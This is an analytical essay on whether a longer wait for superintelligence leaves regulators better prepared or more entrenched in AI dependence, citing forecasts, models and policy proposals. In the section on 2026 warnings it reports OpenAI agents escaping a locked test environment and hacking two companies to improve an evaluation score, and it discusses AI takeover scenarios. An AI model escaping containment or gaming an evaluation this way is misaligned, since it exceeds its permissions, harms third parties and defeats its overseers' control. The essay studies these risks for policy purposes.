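# Does a Longer Road to Superintelligence Erode the Institutions That Would Need to Intervene?

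## The question and how to test it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built it as of December 2026, and forecasters disagree by decades about when anyone will. Many people who fear it want it to come later, to give governments, courts and regulators, which move slowly, more time to prepare. A less familiar worry is that a long wait could leave these institutions weaker, because hospitals, offices and ministries would come to rely on AI, workers would lose the skills to do without it, and AI companies would gain political influence.

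In one scenario, superintelligence arrives in three years, at the end of 2029. The regulator has had little time to hire anyone or to test its powers in court, but the country could still get by without AI, with some difficulty. In another, superintelligence arrives in 2046. The regulator has two decades of case files, a trained staff and perhaps a treaty. But hardly anyone in the economy it oversees has ever run a payroll without AI, and its own staff draft their findings using models rented from the companies they inspect. Which regulator is stronger when superintelligence arrives?

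"The last day" needs a definition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the date on which an AI system with given abilities exists from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. The Point of No Return is the date that matters to a regulator, and it may not be the day superintelligence first exists. Mowshowitz expects people to lose the ability to change course gradually, so a single last day is a useful simplification.

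### Timeline, takeoff and institutional capacity

Here, a *timeline* is the time from now until superintelligence exists, and *takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A long timeline can end in a fast takeoff. For example, a twenty-year timeline could consist of nineteen and a half years of ordinary progress followed by a six-month takeoff.

In a fast takeoff, AI systems would do AI research, and the better AI they produced would supply more research labour. Progress speeds up if each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner, but slows down if the problems get harder faster than the extra labour can make up for. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind interviewed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), described the first, runaway case as something like ten years of progress in six months on a fixed stock of computing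 power.

This loop starts when AI can do the research, whether that is in 2027 or 2045, and nothing in it depends on the date. If it starts later, there will probably be more chips to run it on. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the question of when the loop starts from whether it runs away, for much the same reason. Recent evidence moved Davidson strongly towards an early start but only moderately towards a runaway loop, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow progress later.

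A long timeline mostly gives a regulator more years in which AI is weak. The regulator gets years with nearly dangerous AI only if takeoff is slow. If takeoff is fast, a regulator that has prepared for two decades may have only a few months to intervene.

*Institutional capacity* is the ability of a public body to detect a danger, decide on a response and keep it in force. These abilities can fail separately. For example, a food inspectorate may find a contaminated batch and close the factory, only for a court to reopen it a week later.

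### How many years are in dispute

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and gave a doubling time of about seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure for METR in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models now finish tasks of about a working week and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The horizon lengths are less certain than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time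 horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. Models' judgment also lags. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

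A different METR study did more to change forecasts this autumn. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators got unusually deep access to Anthropic, a leading AI developer. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing the research probably explains most of the gain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone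 deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

Others expect a much longer wait. Erdil told Patel that a runaway loop in the next three years is perhaps 10–20% likely, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The longest forecasts come from Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, said 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outdoes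 a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job at no more than five times the cost, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

These long forecasts deserve some discount. They predate METR's November studies, and the panel's forecasts were already proving too slow. The median expert expected the best model's time horizon, on the stricter measure that requires 80% success, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR recorded 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters most of all. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to eighteen. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, reports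 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in two to three years. Todd's rule would make that two to nine years, though nobody knows whether it holds over such a long period.

The best evidence for a longer wait is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. So informed people hold both the three-year and the twenty-year view. On balance, this autumn's evidence favours the shorter one, and anyone who expects the longer has to explain what will slow AI down.

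### Three kinds of long road

One possible reason for a longer road is that the technology proves hard. The early years of such a road would show the gap Naam describes between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work. People depend on AI only as far as it works, so dependence would grow slowly. But officials might learn little about later systems from the ones they studied in those years, and a late breakthrough could still set off a fast takeoff.

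In another scenario, capable AI exists but spreads slowly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but grants that self-improving AI might change this. Slow adoption is more certain to delay AI's effects on society than to delay superintelligence, which a company could build in a data centre while most offices carried on as before. It delays superintelligence only if progress depends on customers' money or on experience of real work. Regulators can learn a good deal in this scenario, since accidents in one industry happen before the next industry adopts AI. But dependence on AI can also become deepest here, because it builds up through many small decisions and nobody ever votes on their combined effect.

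The last possibility is that governments or companies hold development back, as a number of researchers urged in 2026. A government that can restrain AI for seventeen years already has considerable capacity. If its regulator is strong in 2046, that doesn't show that the delay strengthened it, because it may already have been strong in 2026. If companies hold back instead, public bodies may stay as they were, and the decision to resume may remain with the companies. In either case, people can keep adopting existing models, so dependence on AI can grow even while no more capable models are being developed.

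### How the years weaken or strengthen an institution

*Dependence* means that withdrawing a technology would do serious harm because no substitute is ready. If a benefits office handles every claim with one AI system and closed its paper route years ago, a judge who orders the system shut off also stops the payments. *Deskilling* is the loss of a human skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. For example, a driver who has followed a satnav for ten years may be unable to cross the city without it. *Concentrated influence* is power over public decisions that a few firms or people hold through money, expertise or control of a needed technology. A town council, for instance, thinks hard before fining the only large local employer. None of this requires a hostile AI or a dishonest official. Writers on "gradual disempowerment" fear that people could lose control through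 such steps without any takeover.

More time also lets people prepare. They learn about the danger, just as doctors often discover a drug's rare side effect only after many thousands of patients have taken it. They build public bodies, which takes time. A city can vote for a fire brigade in an evening but needs much longer to train the crew. They also win public support. A ban on smoking in restaurants would have had little chance in most countries in 1960, but two generations later many had one.

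The same development can both prepare an institution to intervene and erode its ability to do so. An inspector who uses AI every day learns how it fails, but after a few years may not be able to do the job without it.

### Four questions

We can ask four questions about the moment when an institution needed to act. They apply to financial derivatives or the ozone layer as well as to AI. Because they are narrower than asking whether the institution was "strong", it is harder to answer them with whatever one already believed.

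1. Did it have the knowledge? Somebody inside had to understand the danger and be able to see the evidence. Access is often the harder part. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a legislator who reads the public version cannot check the central estimate.
2. Did it have the legal authority to restrict the technology, or only to ask questions and publish advice?
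3. Did it have the political independence to use that authority against the industry's wishes, or against a government that sided with the industry?
4. Was there a tolerable substitute? If the institution had said no, people would have needed some other way to get what the technology gave them, at a price that voters would accept.

Dependence removes substitutes. Deskilling removes knowledge, and it also removes substitutes when those substitutes were skilled people. Concentrated influence weakens independence and can block the laws that would grant legal authority. Among the forms of preparation, learning adds knowledge, new public bodies bring authority, and public support makes officials more willing to use it. But none of these automatically provides a substitute. Someone has to build one deliberately, usually while the original still works well and few people see the need.

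The test for erosion is whether the same institution would have done better if it had needed to act early. A bad result on these questions at the end of a long period does not by itself show erosion, because the institution may have been weak from the start. Suppose a river inspectorate misses a poisoning in its thirtieth year. If it also had only two inspectors and no laboratory in its first year, its capacity was always low and the thirty years did not erode it. If it began with six chemists and the factories hired four of them away, its capacity fell. If it kept all six while the number of factories grew from ten to four hundred, its capacity fell relative to the danger. That is also erosion, but only if the delay allowed the factories to multiply. Records of what an institution could do in its first years are often thin, so some verdicts have to stay tentative.

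The same standard applies to preparation, where accidents are the main complication. Institutions often gain their powers just after a disaster, which makes it hard to tell whether the extra years or the disaster caused the change. A country survives a car or plane crash and can legislate afterwards, but the first serious accident with superintelligence might come after the Point of No Return. Powers that institutions gain only after a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that waiting helps.

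## The argument that time allows preparation

People who want superintelligence to come later usually rely on three premises.

1. Safety research, legislation and public understanding take years.
2. Weaker AI systems reveal dangers before anyone builds stronger ones.
3. Institutions use the warning.

If all of these hold, a government that faces superintelligence in 2046 will be better prepared than one that faces it in 2029.

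Hardly anyone disputes that preparation takes years. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) divides the work into safety progress (learning to build the next level of AI safely), risk evaluation (knowing how dangerous that level would be) and capability restraint (being able to hold back when safety requires it). If developers have too little time at each stage to make the next one safe, they will eventually build something that destroys humanity. AI systems can take over much of the safety research, but how much time they have still matters.

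Society has to adapt too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for working on this as well as changing the AI itself, and calls a society's capacity to adapt *resilience*. The argument that time allows preparation holds only if resilience grows, or at least stays steady, during the delay.

### The warnings of 2026

How much researchers can learn from a weaker system depends on how weak it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (September 2026) called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, but wrote that the 2023 proposals for a pause "made little sense" at the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared working on their alignment (getting an AI system to do reliably what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.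 Amodei thinks today's models are far better subjects, and that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

This objection to a 2023 pause applies only to alignment research. A regulator founded in 2023 could have spent the time hiring engineers and defending its powers in court, neither of which required an advanced model. Amodei also runs a company that a pause in 2023 would have stopped. Still, the objection seems right about research, and it makes any long timeline less valuable if AI stays weak until near the end.

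Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down: the speed-up since the summer, as AI took on more of the work of building its successors, and an accident at OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents did little damage. OpenAI paused its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pace of development might have to change to give society time "to harden" around new capabilities.

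This is a nearly ideal example of a useful warning, because a system too weak to cause a catastrophe behaved in a way that would be catastrophic in a stronger one. But the warning may not have come very early. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Willison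 (2026) reports 1,324 signatures by August 2. In an early count, the signatories made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

The case for acting in advance is that nobody can negotiate a treaty, or invent a way to verify one, in the weeks after an emergency begins. The letter lists security measures and oversight among the uses of the extra time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter too soft, and he considers human security measures futile once AI is rapidly improving itself. If he is right, the extra time helps only if people use it to prevent that self-improvement from starting.

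### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) is the most explicit comparison of early and late arrival. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Forethought expects institutions to respond better on the later dates mainly because takeoff would probably be slower. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Improving software is the fastest of these routes and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would run mostly on software, while a later one would depend more on factories. Also, if each gain in intelligence is hard to achieve, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly after that. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning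 and more time to put AI systems they still control to work on the problem. Forethought thinks this helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as pandemics. The later dates also allow eight to eighteen more years of progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions.

The reasoning about takeoff applies to AI that comes late because it is hard to build. Delaying AI by law doesn't make the research harder, so a deliberate delay gives much less reason to expect a slow takeoff.

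The note's two authors, Mia and Will, then each estimated how good the future would be in each case, assuming that AI does not take over. They multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on the ones above it:

| Probability (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
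| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and strike workable compromises | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth roughly 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. The upper end of the second range looks too high, because Mia's four entries for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower Mia's figure from 93% to about 75%. The authors put little weight on the numbers and wrote that on a different day they might have ranked 2027 highest. The table also leaves out AI takeover, which Forethought expects to be less likely on longer timelines, so it is not a forecast that 2045 would be worse overall.

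China is the main reason the 2045 case looks worse. Mia puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that no rival can resist, at 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2045, and thinks such a lead would end in extreme concentration of power about half the time. That contributes 5 percentage points of risk in 2027 and 25 in 2045. The risk from a coup in a dominant United States falls from about 19 points to 2.5, partly because the United States is less likely to be dominant by 2045 and partly because Mia expects a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world to make a coup harder.

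Institutional capacity enters the estimate almost entirely as something that improves with time. Forethought expects governments that have lived with AI for a decade or two to be better at adopting it, but includes no term for officials who can no longer work without it or companies that have grown too powerful to regulate. The closest it comes to erosion is in the bottom row, where Mia lowers the score for 2045 partly out of fear that AI will by then have shifted people's values in ways they would not endorse. The low score for 2045 is therefore not evidence that waiting weakens institutions. Adding some erosion wouldn't change the table much, at least in the top row. If the risk of a coup in a dominant United States stayed at its 2027 level of 22% instead of falling to 7%, Mia's estimated chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power in 2045 would drop by only about five percentage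 points, because the Chinese risk is so much larger.

### Time to adapt after a capability appears

Criminals and terrorists may use AI long before superintelligence exists, and the time available to prepare for such misuse is much shorter than the timeline to superintelligence. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an *adaptation buffer*, the interval between a capability first appearing in the best models and its becoming widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that the first model that can do something dangerous may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls steeply. A couple of years later, a similar model may run on a gaming chip in a laptop. Trying to stop the capability from ever spreading would mean increasingly invasive surveillance, so Toner would rather use the interval to build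 defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping power companies rework their cybersecurity.

Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a while. Researchers can lengthen it by spotting dangerous capabilities sooner, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people make a bioweapon. A clear case came this April when, according to Axios, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Until other people have a model that can do the same, defenders can repair the software. Chinese models that anyone can download are narrowing the gap, which leaves defenders less time.

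A longer timeline to superintelligence helps because fewer new dangers arrive at once, and Toner is pessimistic about a world that has to deal with several within a few years. The longer timeline doesn't lengthen the buffer for each danger. If AI that runs on a laptop gains every new hacking skill within a year of its first appearance, defenders have at most a year to prepare, whether superintelligence comes in 2029 or 2046. Toner doesn't extend the idea to AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

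The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful about institutions. They see AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, the early adoption of those products, and the later adaptation of people's habits. A language model is a method, for example, and an AI code editor is a product, with a large gap between the two. In O'Reilly's summary of their argument, adoption sets the pace of change, and it has to wait until infrastructure and money are available and people have adjusted. They therefore expect the transformation to take decades. According to a course guide from Aalborg University, they believe existing institutions are sufficient to keep humans in control.

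The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also argues that drastic measures are too burdensome. It compares them to nuclear nonproliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although governments could at least control enriched uranium.

This account fits hospitals and tax offices, but not AI companies' own research. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. A health regulator may well have decades to prepare, but the body that oversees AI developers has to watch the one industry where adoption is fast.

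### How long a wait is worth it

Waiting could make superintelligence safer, but people are dying now of diseases it might cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose when to have a risky operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first.

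In the basic model, people have 40 years left to live on average, so they face about a 2.5% chance of death each year. A successful superintelligence would raise their life expectancy to 1,400 years, and a failed one would kill everybody. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and that share is a tenth. The first year of waiting then cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. This outweighs the loss of about 1.25 points from the 2.5% of people who die during the year, half of whom would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19%. That is the best time to launch, because another year would cut the risk by just under 2 points and lose about 2 points to deaths during the wait.

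With the same 50% starting risk, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waits:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Waiting is worthwhile for longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research removes only a thousandth of the risk each year, waiting achieves almost nothing while people keep dying. If it removes nine-tenths each year, the risk falls to about 1% in under two years, and waiting longer achieves little.

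The best pause is shorter if conditions worsen during the wait. In a more detailed version of the model, AI is ready to launch, again with a 50% risk, and safety research goes very fast for a few months before slowing in stages. The best pause is 4.1 years at normal death rates, but only 1.3 years if the death rate doubles, because more people die in each year of waiting. The rate might double if near-superintelligent AI helped people make bioweapons or set off a war.

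Bostrom's model contains no institutions, but their erosion could be represented as a change in its inputs, and it would not always be a reason to hurry. If weaker institutions let more people die each year from other causes, the best wait gets shorter. If they slow safety research, the best wait can get longer, because the same work takes more time. A drop in the rate of safety progress from 50% to 10% lengthens it from 3.9 to 9.4 years. Waiting becomes pointless only when research nearly stops.

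The model counts only people alive today, which favors an earlier launch. *The go/no-go model is not meant to show*, a response to the paper, gives an example in which the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Under the model, the launch would happen while the risk was still 32%. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept much longer delays.

Bostrom agrees with Amodei about which years are valuable for research. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so for many settings he thinks it best to move quickly to that point and then pause, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Institutions, by contrast, take so long to build that they need the early years, including those when AI is still too weak to teach alignment researchers much.

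### Whether institutions use the time

The argument's weakest premise is that institutions will use the warning, and several people who want more time partly concede that it is weak. In June, Amodei described the policy apparatus that would have to respond as "slow and rickety". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks AI already moves too fast for institutions and that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Leicht expects that without better plans, policymakers will choose a flawed version of pacing.

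The response to this summer's warnings was quick, but most of it was voluntary. In a letter of September 4 (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws described recent misbehaviour by AI models as a "warning shot". They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. These legislators had understood the danger within weeks, but they lacked the authority to slow the whole industry, so they asked the AI companies to arrange the pacing themselves.

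Preparations had advanced somewhat by the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar measures for the whole industry, and that Washington has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay instead outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside every leading company, and limits on speed. One limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve the next one.

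Such a rule would add very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if it started in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a longer slowdown with China. The estimated delays come from a model with wide uncertainty, but none of them is long enough to build a regulator.

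Defenders of the argument reply that institutions need time to act, even if they may waste most of it. Carlsmith adds that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before when they wanted to. On this view, today's hesitant response is a poor guide to what governments would do in 2035, and it makes sense to build the means to slow or stop AI development now, so that they are ready when people want to use them. Toner argues that local governments, companies and individuals can all build defences against misuse, so a good deal of preparation can happen even if national governments are slow.

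This argument gives strong reason to think extra time is valuable, and it makes a few more years look clearly better than a few months. It is less convincing about decades. Carlsmith thinks the will to restrain AI might grow as AI transforms the world, but dependence on AI could grow too.

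## The argument that time entrenches AI

Dependence on a technology often grows while people are still finding out what is wrong with it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a young technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, change is slow and expensive. He called this the *dilemma of control*. Croy (1996) retells one of his examples in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Those harms are obvious today, but it is now hard to change how people build and use cars.

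*Entrenchment* is the process by which a technology becomes hard to restrict because people, firms and the state have built around it. Restricting one technology can mean changing others too. A country that wants fewer cars also has to rearrange its housing, shops and freight. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes a less obvious route to entrenchment, which Collingridge found in electricity planning and called the hedging circle. Planners who fear blackouts assume that demand will grow fast and build power stations to match. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity, demand rises, and the forecast looks right. Something similar could happen with AI if companies build data centres for the demand they expect and then price AI cheaply enough to fill them.

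Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply, and keeping several options open even if that reduces efficiency somewhat. A benefits office that followed this advice would pay to keep its paper process running. Croy objects that nobody can decide how much flexibility to keep without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says people can't know early on.

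Croy answers that knowledge comes by degrees. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was much easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908. A technology can therefore spend years in a period when people know something about its dangers and can still act. AI is probably in that period now. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment this summer, officials learned something they could not have learned from the models of 2023. Most countries could also still restrict AI without shutting hospitals. How long the period lasts depends on how fast officials learn and how fast they lose the freedom to act.

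### Callander's race

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025), of Stanford's business school, treats regulation as a race between policymakers and a new interest group, the industry they regulate. Callander thinks laboratory tests reveal only a little about a technology's harms, and that people learn most about its effects on society by using it. To learn more, regulators have to let the industry grow, but a bigger industry has more power to block whatever they decide to do. If tests could reveal the harms, regulators should instead wait for the results before letting the industry grow. Callander asks whether officials will still have the power to act once they find out about a harm, whereas other economists had asked whether officials can find out before it happens.

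A rich industry isn't automatically a powerful one. Politicians want votes, and Callander lists four things that let an interest group deliver or withhold them:

- **Numbers:** how many voters work in the industry or elsewhere in its value chain.
- **Message:** how much sympathy the public has for it.
- **Money:** what it can spend on campaigns.
- **Coverage:** where its voters live, given the electoral rules. Ten thousand workers in closely fought districts count for more than the same number in safe ones.

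AI companies have plenty of money but few employees. Businesses that depend on AI could make up for that by giving the companies political support. If most small businesses ran on AI, their owners, who live in every district, would have a reason to oppose restrictions. But the public might turn against the companies if AI took people's jobs. Money alone can also bring political influence quickly. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which used the market value of its largest firms to become the biggest contributor to the 2024 US elections. The AI industry's own lobbying since 2023 is a more direct test of whether its money has that effect.

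The first companies to succeed in the market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can use it against competitors as well as regulators. For instance, they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own products. Newcomers then have a reason to copy the established approach, and alternatives go unexplored. This weakens the case for waiting, because in 2036 researchers might discover a safer way to build AI but find that the law favours the older one.

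Callander proposes two remedies. One is to stop market power from turning into political power, mainly by giving an independent agency authority over AI. Legislators would find it hard to overrule the agency wherever that takes a supermajority, as it often does in the US Senate. The danger is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry steers its regulator towards the industry's own interests. Callander thinks a new agency dedicated to AI would be less prone to capture, and asks how American finance would look if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after. At a minimum, legislators could decide in advance which existing agency will regulate AI, so that companies can't choose a friendly one.

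The other remedy is to shape the industry so that no part of it has all the ingredients of political power. A government might separate the firms with the most money from those with many employees and a popular message. Callander hopes that rival AI firms would then lobby against each other and reveal what they know about the technology. This hope is hard to reconcile with his earlier work with Li, which found that competition makes it harder to get companies to disclose harms.

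Both remedies require legislators to act before they know which rules they want. They can do this by creating an agency with the power to halt dangerous products, without first deciding which products are dangerous. Legislators can grant that power years before anyone knows how it should be used, which makes Collingridge's dilemma less severe. However, Callander gives no data on how quickly industries gain political power, and the outcome of the race depends on that speed.

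### A worked example

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that after *t* years regulators have a fraction 1 − e^(−0.2t) of the knowledge they need. They start with none, and each year they remove about 18% of their remaining ignorance. Their freedom to act is e^(−bt), which starts at 1 and shrinks faster the larger *b* is. It combines the other three of the four questions: legal authority, political independence and a tolerable substitute. Effective capacity is the product of knowledge and freedom, since neither is much use without the other:

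capacity = (1 − e^(−0.2t)) × e^(−bt)

| Years from now | Capacity if b = 0.1 | Capacity if b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

With *b* at 0.1, regulators lose half their freedom to act every seven years. Their capacity peaks after about five and a half years and then declines, so they would be much stronger if superintelligence arrived in 2029 than if it arrived in 2046. With *b* at 0.02, they lose half their freedom only every 35 years. Their capacity peaks after about twelve years and then barely falls, so 2046 is clearly the better date. The two dates are equally good when *b* is about 0.046, which halves regulators' freedom every fifteen years. People who agree that regulators learn with time and that industries become harder to restrict can therefore still disagree about whether to want more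 time, largely because they assume different values of *b*.

In Callander's account, knowledge and political power both come from the industry's growth. If the industry grows half as fast, both rates halve. If *b* was 0.1 before the slowdown, capacity still peaks at 0.38, but after eleven years instead of five and a half. Slower growth gives regulators more time to act near the peak but doesn't raise it. Callander's remedies would raise it, because they lower *b* without slowing learning.

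The model leaves out a lot. A serious accident can suddenly restore lost freedom. Public opinion can turn against an industry over decades, as it did with smoking, which would make *b* negative. Knowledge can also become outdated, so officials who understood the AI of 2026 well might understand little about the AI of 2040.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many small, locally sensible decisions, without any AI trying to seize power. They describe a deeper loss than the political defeat of Callander's regulators, because the state itself stops needing its citizens.

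Kulveit and colleagues begin with why governments, markets and culture serve people reasonably well today. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs workers and paying customers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need does more than voting to keep institutions serving people's interests, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

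AI could remove the need for human labor. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, but AI may come to do almost all mental work. Competition makes it hard to limit AI's use. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Some displacement happens before AI can do the work, because people stop training for jobs they expect it to take, which leaves fewer of them able to compete with it.

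The effects differ between the three systems:

- **The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and most people pay for it out of wages. Without wages, they would have much less say over what companies produce.
- **The state.** Governments that live on oil money tend to neglect their citizens, since they don't need their taxes. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Human soldiers and police can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and an obedient machine would not.
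- **Culture.** Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, and those that ruined their followers tended to die out. Once AI can write and spread ideas by itself, that limit disappears.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one social system to rescue another often just moves the problem. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, and become richer still. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but can no longer change the direction of society. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI makes more profitable use of both. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

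*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a loss of human influence as permanent only when people also have no realistic means of getting it back. A country whose voters could still rebuild a human civil service over ten years would be in trouble, but it would not have reached the Point of No Return.

The comparison with oil states is the best historical evidence in the argument, but it is mixed. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. However, Norway still needed its people to work, and no country has ever been able to do without both its people's taxes and their labour.

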